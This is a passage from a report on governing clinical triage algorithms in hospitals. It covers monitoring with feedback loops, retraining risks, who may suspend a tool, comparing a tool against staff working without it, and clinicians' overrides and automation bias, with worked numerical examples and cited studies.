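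Sequential tests still take time to raise an alarm on real records. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated monitoring of a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using 2,434 patients from a San Francisco hospital. The chart suggested that the model's calibration began to shift in May 2020, but the alarm came in late 2020, even though the settings allowed a generous 20% chance of a false alarm.

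### Why success can look like failure

Measured accuracy can also fall because a tool is working. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without early treatment. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff act on the alerts, and their treatment prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
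| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |

The software is as good as before and 40 people are better off, but a governance committee that saw only the two percentages might switch it off. If treatment had saved all 80, measured sensitivity would be 0%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, sensitivity was underestimated by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, both in relative terms. Kopanitsa's results may partly reflect this effect too, because preventing deterioration in high-risk patients lowers the calibration slope.

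The last row of the table gives a partial solution. Ansari and colleagues show that if the tool affects care only through its alerts, treatment does not distort the results for unflagged patients. A hospital can therefore track how many of them deteriorate. A rise is worth investigating because it could mean that the tool is missing more people, that patients are sicker, or that staff are neglecting those with low scores.

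A model can also look accurate because staff act on its predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine such a case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. Their model gives patients with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors use a cut-off of 10% for offering a machine that oxygenates the blood, so these patients go without it and die. The prediction looks correct, and retraining on the new records lowers the predicted chance to 0%. A triage alert can also make its own prediction count as correct if it prompts a staff decision on which the recorded outcome depends, as with the Sepsis-3 definition.

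So neither a high nor a low accuracy figure is enough to judge a tool that staff are using. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that a model can go on separating high-risk from low-risk patients well while its use harms them, and that a decline in that ability after installation can be a sign of benefit.

### Ways to correct for treatment, and their costs

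The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients. The software runs in silent mode for these patients, so analysts can compare its scores with outcomes the tool did not influence. In the example, estimating sensitivity with a standard error of 5.7 points requires 50 patients who deteriorate while their alerts are withheld. Staff would have prevented 20 of those deteriorations if they had seen the alerts. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding alerts is harder to justify once staff rely on a tool and it has become standard care.

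*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that withholding scores from some patients can be more ethical than scoring everyone. If a hospital retrains a model on patients whose care the model has influenced, everyone gets less accurate scores, whereas withholding confines the harm to a small group. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the total harm from a well-chosen group grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has only about four times the harm. A small hospital would therefore have to withhold scores from a larger share of its patients than a large health system would to learn the same amount.

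Causal adjustment denies nobody an alert. Analysts estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. In Ansari and colleagues' method, the number prevented depends on the share of patients who receive the treatment before and after installation, and on how much the treatment helps them:

prevented = (share treated after × average benefit) − (share treated before × average benefit)

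If none of the 1,000 patients in the example would have had the treatment without the tool, and all 200 flagged patients now get it, preventing an average of 0.2 deteriorations each, the alerts prevented 40 deteriorations. Adding these to the 60 observed gives the true sensitivity of 80% and positive predictive value of 40%. But if the analysts wrongly put the benefit at 0.3, they will calculate 83% and 50%. Overestimating the treatment's benefit makes the tool look better than it is, which harms patients if a failing tool stays in use as a result.

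The estimate of benefit assumes that the records include everything that affects both which patients get treated and how they fare, and nobody can fully test that assumption. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit ward alerts that recalculate a score every 15 minutes.

A simpler approach is to monitor only the patients who did not get the treatment. Feng and colleagues (2022) show that this can work under certain assumptions, for example that staff decide whom to treat using only information included in the analysis. It works less well when staff trust the tool too much. If they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated high-risk patients are left to check, and a decline in the tool's performance among high-risk patients takes much longer to detect.

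In a chart review, clinicians read patients' records and judge whether a flagged patient was really at risk, and whether the alert or something else prompted the treatment. No patient has to go without an alert, but reviewers spend hours away from other work and read private records. They may also judge with hindsight, and they still have to guess what would have happened without treatment. Reviewing a random 100 of the 800 unflagged patients in the example would turn up only two or three who deteriorated, so it is more efficient to identify all 20 from their outcomes and then read their records.

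A hospital can also switch the tool on and off for whole units or periods in random order, and compare how patients do. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising units, hospitals or teams because this measures the effect on patients directly. Patients in an "off" period go without alerts, which leads to 40 avoidable deteriorations per 1,000 patients if the tool works as in the example. If it doesn't work, those patients lose nothing and their nurses answer fewer false alarms. The trial is therefore easiest to defend when the hospital doesn't know whether the tool works, which is usually at the start. Trials can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed.

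Randomising treatment doesn't always reveal a decline in an algorithm's performance sooner. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts readmission to hospital and compared six monitoring methods with a naive one that ignored treatment. The naive method was the fastest in some scenarios and among the slowest in others, so a hospital could not rely on it. Randomly assigning follow-up appointments led to earlier alarms when the decline affected patients who had an appointment, but later alarms when it affected those who did not. The method that performed best in these simulations checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, and it worked about as well without randomisation. A hospital should run simulations like these before asking patients to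 bear the burden of a trial.

### The danger of retraining

Retraining a model on recent data usually helps when the model has had no influence on the patients in those data, as in tests on past records. Retraining is riskier when the tool is in use. In the example, 40% of flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, but only 20% did in the new records. A model trained on those records without information about the treatment will rate such patients as lower risk. Some will fall below the alert threshold and no longer get early treatment, so more of them will deteriorate.

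Researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated the use of predictive models in intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using one for kidney injury. When the two were introduced together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that monitors each tool separately could miss the cause of such a decline. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* stresses the need to record which patients a model's predictions affected, so that later analysts can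 account for the effect.

Scotland has faced the problem with SPARRA, a national score that predicts who will have an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can use it to offer extra care. Its developers trained version 4 on records from a period when doctors could already see version 3 scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* warns that if those doctors had successfully helped people with a certain risk factor, version 4 might treat the factor as harmless. The paper suggests showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduces accuracy but avoids taking care away from people who need it.

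Retraining also complicates monitoring. In the 2022 simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining delayed alarms, either because it had already fixed the problem or because it had only partly hidden it. They recommend using separate patients for retraining and monitoring. The nausea example used 40% of patients for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Such a split leaves a small hospital with even fewer patients for detecting a decline.

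### Models that decline to give a score

Some models can detect unfamiliar patients and withhold a score, which protects those patients sooner than a monthly chart could. The sepsis model COMPOSER stores two sets of examples from its training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. It compares each new set of readings from a patient with both sets. If neither match is close enough, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no score. Possible reasons for a poor match include an unusual patient, a faulty reading or too many missing values.

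Shashikumar and colleagues tested this on data from 515,720 patients and more than six million predictions. COMPOSER withheld about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. Across the test groups, a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their predictions withheld in the hours that mattered. In a second hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

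The share of indeterminate patients is also a useful monitoring signal because it is available immediately, without waiting for outcomes. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest reviewing it weekly or monthly and adjusting the model if it rises. It would miss the failure in the oxygen example, because the patients would still resemble those in the training data and the model would go on scoring them wrongly. Patients from a group that was rare in the training data may also be scored less often than others, and a hospital should check for this. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do differently for an indeterminate patient. One possibility is to order the missing tests.

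### What monitoring has caught, and what it costs

Few hospitals have published results from continuous monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one programme, which combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking to evaluate an AI agent built into a patient record system. The paper argues that hospitals can't leave quality monitoring to later audits and user complaints. The agent is not a triage tool, but a hospital could use the same methods to monitor a triage algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) gives indicators that suit triage better, including alert volume, response times, missing data and accuracy for each patient group.

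A routine check at the University of Pennsylvania's health system found that an algorithm had become less accurate. The algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said that the algorithm failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. The check detected the problem only after this harm had occurred. Parikh also said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms.

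In Kopanitsa's study, two triage models ran for a year and a half or more, with no change to the software or the threshold, while their calibration got steadily worse. The study can't show how often hospitals catch such problems in time, because it excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or whose threshold had changed. It therefore left out the cases where somebody noticed a decline and fixed it.

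Vendors often leave monitoring to the hospital. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after installation. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor these tools routinely.

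The best available estimate of the work involved is Stanford's 115 hours for auditing two models, mentioned earlier. At that rate, a yearly audit of 20 models would take 1,150 hours, well over half of one full-time job, not counting time spent investigating alarms or fixing faults. Automatic checks on inputs, scores and alert volume should take much less time per model once built, so a hospital with little money could start with those and reserve chart review for the tools that can do the most harm.

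Small hospitals need help with the statistics as well as the cost, because extra staff time can't make up for having few critically ill patients. If 20 hospitals that each see 10 such patients a month used the same version of a tool and pooled their results, they would have 200 a month, enough to detect a shared fall in sensitivity to 65% almost at once. The pooled results would still miss a fault at just one hospital. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* explores a shared monitoring service of this general kind, but so far only in a computer-based feasibility study.

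## Who in the hospital can switch the algorithm off, and when should they?

The best-documented suspension of a clinical triage algorithm happened in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses had reported too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked how far alert numbers had risen. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The table compares a week before the first COVID-19 case with a week after it:

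| Daily figures for all 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | Down 35% |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 | Up 43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. That can't explain the whole rise, because even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, the model performing badly on a new disease, or both. The average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to 57.

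Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show whether the pause helped patients. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Even correct alerts could have been little use, because many hospitals designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

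Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly. If that was true in Michigan in April 2020, a higher threshold might have reduced the workload while keeping the alerts for the patients at highest risk. The pause is good evidence that nurses' complaints can get an algorithm suspended, but it does little to show that suspension was the best response.

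It is not clear who ordered the pause. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek interviewed Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee. Singh said that nurses had reported alerts at "levels that felt untenable" and that their reports ultimately led to the pause, but he did not say who decided on it. The alerts later resumed. When the study was published in late 2021, Singh said the threshold in use for inpatients was 6, the same as before.

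The hospital seems to have stopped the alerts but not the scoring. Kamran and colleagues report that the model scored all adult stays from October 2018 to December 2020, a period that includes the pause.

### Other suspensions and withdrawals

Michigan was probably not alone. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) reports that Epic's first model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. But few hospitals have published an account of when and why they stopped a triage tool and what happened to patients afterwards.

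University of Wisconsin Health is more open than most about the tools it no longer uses. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, report ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that the hospital rejected before using it in patient care. They use "retirement" only for a tool that worked but was no longer needed. One retired model predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the department got busier, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the prediction. The hospital did not withdraw any of these tools for failing in use. In the NHS Pathways case mentioned earlier, the supplier, not a hospital, retired the module.

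Tools may fail more often than the few published cases suggest. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no formal system monitors Epic's sepsis tool across hospitals. Nobody has to report centrally when faulty AI causes a patient to get the wrong care. A hospital can therefore switch off an alert without other hospitals that use the same software finding out.

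### Who has the authority

Suppose a software upgrade at 2am on a Saturday stops pulse readings from reaching the algorithm in the invented emergency department. A nurse notices that patients with a fast pulse are getting low scores. Several people could stop the algorithm, but they differ in how quickly they can act and how much they know.

IT staff can often disable the alerts within minutes, but they may not know how much clinicians depend on them, so they have good reason to wait for a clinical instruction. The vendor may be able to correct the fault or switch off the software remotely, but it can't see what is happening in the waiting room.

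The person best placed to decide is usually the tool's clinical owner, a named clinician in the service that uses it, such as the head of the emergency department. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, proposes that every tool have a clinical owner and an oversight committee. The article is about heart tests, and the scheme is one surgeon's untested proposal, but it would suit a triage algorithm too. The hospital would remain responsible for oversight even when the vendor supplies the updates, and would keep its own record of which version is running. Ngwu argues that oversight works only if someone has both the information and the authority to act.

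A chief medical officer or chief nursing officer can normally tell staff across the hospital to stop using a tool. They are most useful when a fault affects several departments or the clinical owner can't be reached, but they may know little about the algorithm.

The governance committee can consider all the evidence, but it is likely to be the slowest to act. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* schedules a 90-minute meeting each month, with extra meetings if necessary. The committee can endorse a new tool only if at least six of the nine voting departments are present and everyone voting agrees. The charter has no procedure for suspending a tool and lists no contact for urgent problems outside working hours. Requiring unanimity is sensible when introducing a tool, but if the committee also required it for suspensions, a single department could keep a failing tool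 running.

Authority can also be divided between committees. Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital operations committee at Michigan chose the sepsis model's alert threshold. A nurse who complains about too many alerts may therefore need one committee to change the threshold and another to review the model.

Wisconsin has a main committee and a smaller group for each tool. The smaller groups keep meeting after a tool goes live, so its clinical users and data specialists continue to review it together. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about algorithms that vendors include in larger products without advertising them as algorithms, which would leave it unable to suspend them.

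England has a national standard, DCB0160, for managing the clinical risks of health IT. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the organisation that uses a system must assess the risks in its own setting and can demand the manufacturer's safety report. It must also nominate a senior clinician with a current professional registration as its clinical safety officer (NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*). Nurses therefore have a named person to contact about a failing tool, but that person is not necessarily on call at night.

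DCB0160 also needs updating. The current version dates from 2018, and English health bodies must "have regard to" it, which is a weaker duty than to comply. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* summarises 11 focus groups held in 2025. All the groups identified critical gaps, including AI governance, and participants wanted better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply. A consultation on improving the standard closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

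| Scheme | Who oversees the tool | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine | A committee that meets monthly | Not stated |
| University of Wisconsin Health | A main committee and a group for each tool | The committee, through its process for decommissioning tools |
| Ngwu's proposal | A named clinical owner and an oversight committee | Whoever the hospital gives authority to restrict, pause or withdraw it |
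| DCB0160 | A named clinical safety officer | Left to the organisation |

None of these schemes names a person who can stop a tool at night. A hospital could let the senior nurse or doctor on duty pause the alerts until the next working day, when the clinical owner would have to confirm or end the pause. IT staff would need instructions to carry out such requests immediately. A nurse who noticed a problem would then need to persuade only one person, who is already in the building.

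### Compare the tool with the fallback

When a tool gets worse, the hospital has to decide whether to switch it off by comparing it with the fallback, which is whatever staff would use instead. Comparing it with its own past performance doesn't answer that question, because switching it off won't bring back the earlier version.

Suppose staff working alone identify 70 of every 100 critically ill patients in time. When the hospital installed the algorithm, staff using it identified 85, but an audit now finds that they identify 75. The tool has lost two-thirds of its benefit, but without it staff would miss five more patients in every 100, so the hospital should keep it on while trying to repair it. If staff using the tool identified only 65, the hospital should switch it off, because they would do better without it.

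These figures are for staff and software together. The algorithm's sensitivity alone would be misleading, because staff find some patients the software misses and fail to respond to some it flags. Staff can do worse with a tool than without one if false alarms take up their time or low scores falsely reassure them.

A hospital that switches the algorithm off might be able to give staff a simple alert based on vital signs instead, like the one that reduced deaths in the Saudi trial. If staff would identify 78 patients with the alert and 75 with the algorithm, the hospital should replace the algorithm, even though staff identify more patients with it than they would without any tool.

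False alarms also matter, so a committee can decide in advance how many extra ones it would accept to find one more critically ill patient. If it would accept 20, a tool that finds five more of these patients than the fallback is worth keeping as long as it causes no more than 100 extra false alarms. Decision-curve analysis, which Ngwu recommends considering, formalises this kind of trade-off.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

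A nurse who suspects a fault at 2am can't wait for an audit. Whether to pause the tool depends on how likely the fault is and how much harm it would do. Let G be the number of extra critically ill patients, per 100, whom staff find when the tool is working. Let L be the number they lose, compared with working alone, when it is faulty. Pausing is better on average if

chance of a fault > G ÷ (G + L)

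In the example, G is 15. If the suspected fault would reduce the number found from 70 to 65, L is 5 and the nurse should be at least 75% sure before asking for a pause. If missing pulse readings make so many patients look well that staff would find only 40, L is 30 and a one-in-three chance is enough. Staff should therefore pause the algorithm quickly if they suspect a fault that makes very ill patients look healthy, but a gradual decline can usually wait until the morning. In doubtful cases, an on-screen warning that scores may be wrong is a less disruptive first step.

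An audit leaves uncertainty too. Suppose the figures of 75 with the tool and 70 without it each come from a sample of 100 critically ill patients. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 6.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points worse than the fallback to 17 points better. Each sample would need about 640 critically ill patients for a true difference of five points to be twice the standard error. A hospital with 50 such patients a month would need more than a year to collect one sample.

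In the meantime, the committee has to act on the more likely answer. With no other evidence, there is roughly a four-in-five chance that the tool in this example is better than the fallback, so it should stay on. If the audit had found 65 instead of 75, there would be roughly a four-in-five chance that the tool was worse, and the committee should suspend it. Waiting for conventional statistical proof before suspending a tool could leave a probably harmful one in use for a year or more. The comparison is weaker still if the fallback figure is several years old, because patients and staffing may have changed since.

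### Thresholds fixed in advance

If the original approval does not state what would trigger a suspension, such as a fixed minimum for the number of patients found, a slow decline may never prompt a decision. If the number falls from 85 to 83 and then to 81, each fall looks too small to justify a suspension, and the committee may still be waiting when the number drops below 70.

Ngwu's suggested triggers include worse calibration, large differences between patient groups, too many false alarms and clinically important missed cases. Yousef and colleagues likewise recommend that laboratories using AI decide beforehand when staff should escalate a problem and what should happen if the software fails. For the invented emergency department, such a plan might look like this:

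| Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse readings missing for 20% of patients for an hour | Senior clinician on duty | Pause the alerts, tell every nurse and start the fallback |
| Alerts 40% above normal for a week | Clinical owner | Check staffing, then raise the threshold or pause |
| Staff with the tool find fewer critically ill patients than the fallback would | Governance committee | Suspend |
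| The tool does worse than the fallback for one unit or patient group | Governance committee | Restrict its use and investigate |

Wong and colleagues' figures suggest how quickly the second trigger might work. The 24 hospitals had a combined 921 alerts a day in the week of the first COVID-19 case, 1,042 two weeks later and 1,363 the week after that. A trigger set at 40% above normal would have been reached in that last week, about when Michigan paused its alerts, so monitoring total alerts might not have been any faster than listening to the nurses.

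A formal trigger could still have prompted action at hospitals where nobody complained or managers did not listen. But hospitals also need to act on reports of problems that no trigger covers. Finlayson and colleagues recommend giving frontline staff a way to report suspected dataset shift to the governance committee. For sudden events such as a new disease, they list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses, depending on the cause.

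### Switching off only part of it

Sometimes the best option is to switch the tool off in some places but not others. Suppose half of the 100 critically ill patients are in the emergency department and half are on the wards:

| | Emergency department (50 patients) | Wards (50 patients) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on everywhere | 42 | 33 | 75 |
| Tool off everywhere | 33 | 37 | 70 |
| Tool on only in the emergency department | 42 | 37 | 79 |

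A committee that looked only at the totals would keep the tool on everywhere and miss four patients on the wards whom staff would have found without it. But with so few patients, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. Restricting the tool is easier to justify if the difference also has a plausible cause, such as a new form that only the wards use.

Switching the algorithm off for some groups of patients can create new risks. If a hospital stops scoring patients who speak little English because their scores are unreliable, staff may take the lack of an alert to mean that these patients are safe. The screen should show that the algorithm has not assessed them, and someone should be responsible for checking them.

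Raising the alert threshold is another partial measure. A hospital could also send alerts to a small response team instead of every bedside nurse. This may give staff enough time to use the software properly, although it does not improve the software itself.

### When staff are out of practice

The figure of 70 for staff working alone may be out of date. If nurses have relied on the algorithm for years, or the hospital has cut the regular checks that used to find deteriorating patients, staff may find only 60 when the algorithm is first switched off.

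Suppose a hospital has 100 critically ill patients a month, and staff using a failing tool find 65 of them. After the hospital switches the tool off, staff find 60 in the first month, 65 in the second and 70 in every month after that. They miss five more patients in the first month than they would have with the tool on, but by the end of the third month they have found the same total, and from the fourth month the total is higher. Suspending the tool is therefore the right choice if the fault will take a long time to repair, but keeping it on may be better if a reliable repair is only a few weeks away.

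The hospital can avoid much of this loss by preparing the fallback in advance. It could bring in extra nurses for the first weeks, restore regular checks or switch on a simpler alert. Practice sessions without the algorithm would show whether staff still know what to do. Staff can also keep in practice by assigning their own urgency level before they see the algorithm's, as nurses do with KATE.

Staff need to know when the tool is off. They also need to know which patients it is no longer checking, who will check them instead and how often. If nobody tells the night shift that the tool is off, nurses may take a screen without alerts to mean that no patient is at risk.

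### Conditions for restarting

If possible, a hospital that suspends the alerts should keep the algorithm running in silent mode. Analysts can then check its accuracy and count how many critically ill patients staff find on their own. That count shows how well the fallback currently works, and is hard to obtain while the tool is in use. Silent mode does not help if the software has stopped running or is slowing down the patient record system.

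The checks a hospital needs before restarting the algorithm depend on why it stopped. After a technical fault, IT staff should identify the cause, correct it and confirm on recent patients that the readings reach the model. This might take a day if the fault was simple, such as a reading sent to the wrong field. If the hospital stopped the tool because staff could not answer all the alerts, the clinical owner needs evidence that there are now fewer alerts or that more staff are available. In the 24 hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, alerts were still rising five weeks after the first COVID-19 case, so a hospital that restarted after two weeks might have had the same problem again.

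A decline in accuracy takes longer to resolve. Michigan's current charter calls for a six-month silent run before the committee decides whether to adopt a new tool. If a hospital with 50 critically ill patients a month ran a suspended tool silently for the same period, it would have 300 such patients to analyse. It could estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within roughly 5 percentage points, compared with 11 points after one month.

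A repaired or updated model may need a different alert threshold, as the second version of Epic's model did. A hospital that suspended the first version and wants to restart with the second should treat it as a new tool and test it from the beginning.

The hospital should turn the algorithm back on in one unit first, as it would with a new tool. The clinical owner can compare the number of critically ill patients found there with the fallback figure and check whether staff answer the alerts in time. Singh and Kamran and colleagues do not say what Michigan checked before it turned its alerts back on.

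Every suspension should have a date by which the committee will decide whether to restart the tool, extend the suspension or withdraw it. Without one, the hospital may keep paying for software that nobody uses, or someone may switch it back on because staff have forgotten the original complaint. If the repaired tool still does no better than the fallback, the hospital should withdraw it.

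## Can a single nurse or doctor overrule the algorithm?

A nurse or doctor can usually overrule a triage algorithm for one patient, but overrides are not a dependable safeguard. Clinicians often accept wrong recommendations and sometimes reject correct ones. They may also lack the time to disagree, or worry about how their employer will respond. From January 2027, a California law will require hospitals to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. The governor vetoed a second bill that would have protected clinicians from punishment for using that judgement.

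Suppose the software recommends level 3 for the 70-year-old man from earlier, but the triage nurse thinks he looks sicker than his readings suggest. Hospital policy lets her choose level 2. In practice, she can overrule the software only if she has time for a second look and doesn't have to find a supervisor first. If her manager marks her down for overruling it, she may accept the software's recommendation next time.

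### How often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation

An override depends on someone noticing that the software is wrong, and experiments suggest that clinicians often don't. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, for example one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased predictions made no significant difference.

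A biased prediction therefore did about four times as much harm as an ordinary one did good. On these figures, if more than one prediction in five were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%), the clinicians would have done better without AI. On a real ward, the harm might be smaller because clinicians can examine the patient and ask a colleague, or larger because they are busier.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed AI training. One group could consult correct advice from a language model on six cases, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Newer models make fewer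 mistakes, but people may check a tool less carefully if it is nearly always right.

Clinicians who rely on software may also lose some of the skill they need to overrule it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also quite different from triage.

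### When the override is the mistake

Overriding an accurate tool can also harm patients. Farouk (2026) made this case to California lawmakers on behalf of the state's hospital association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, arguing that such tools save lives when clinicians use them appropriately.

Some evidence suggests that when clinicians and software disagree, the software is right more often. In the KATE study, reviewers kept the nurse's triage level in 41% of the disputed records they checked. The nurses had not seen the model's answer, so the study doesn't measure overrides directly, and the reviewers belonged to the team that built the model.

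*Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability to identify when higher dispatch levels are warranted* (Clawson, Olola and colleagues, 2007) examined real overrides of London ambulance dispatch software. It compared calls that dispatchers had moved to a higher priority with calls left at the recommended one, and checked both against what paramedics found. It concluded that the software's coding was more accurate than the dispatchers' judgement. However, Clawson had invented the dispatch system. The system also follows a fixed protocol, so the result may not apply to machine-learned tools.

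More patients may die when clinicians respond late to a correct alert. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS, a machine-learned sepsis alert, had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the hospital death rate was 18.7% lower in relative terms among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Better staffing may explain part of the difference, since clinicians probably respond faster on well-staffed wards.

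How freely a hospital should allow overrides depends on their consequences as well as how often they are right. Suppose that in one month nurses raise 40 patients above the software's urgency level. They are right in 15 cases, and those ill patients are seen sooner, but the 25 mistakes make other patients wait. The nurses also lower 40 patients and are right in 35 cases, but the other five patients are seriously ill and wait too long. A hospital could reasonably let any nurse raise a patient's urgency alone but ask for a quick second opinion before anyone lowers it, even though the nurses were right far more often when lowering it.

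### Supervisors, time limits and performance scores

A nurse who is right about a patient may still be unable to override the algorithm. MeriTalk reports that Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who cannot override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away". He was introducing a bill on the subject, and his remark doesn't show how common such rules are.

The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) gives the most detailed account of these pressures. It covers Kaiser's advice nurses, who answer patients' triage calls, and draws on interviews with seven current and former nurses. They said that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time affects their monthly scores. Calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more.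 They also said nurses have to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice.

Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, has seen colleagues get lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendation. Her own score once fell because she repeated advice to a patient who she feared had heart problems. In 2024, Kaiser also tested software that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) mentions a woman who answers patients' calls at Kaiser and has struggled with empathy scoring because her voice is hoarse.

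Kaiser disputes the central claim. A spokesperson said that it does not assess performance by average call time or enforce call time metrics, and that people review and oversee its call centre tools. The company would not give details of its internal systems, and without the scores and the rules behind them, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Several of the nurses were union representatives, and their union was about to negotiate a new contract with Kaiser.

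There is also no direct evidence that the pressure harmed patients. Nurses rarely learn what happens after a call, and a 2024 request for state records found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. One nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, said she had not seen anyone fired over long calls. But a nurse who believes that disagreeing with the software will lower her score has a reason to follow it, even if hospital policy permits her to disagree.

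### Who is liable

Clinicians can face legal trouble whichever way they decide. Malpractice cases usually depend mainly on whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. If the nurse accepts level 3 and the man collapses in the waiting room, his lawyer can argue that a competent nurse would have seen how ill he was. If the software had recommended level 2 and she had assigned a less urgent level, the lawyer could point to the warning she rejected. Liz Ortega, the California Assembly member who wrote the vetoed bill, calls this a "double bind" in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* and says workers who override the machine also risk retaliation at work.

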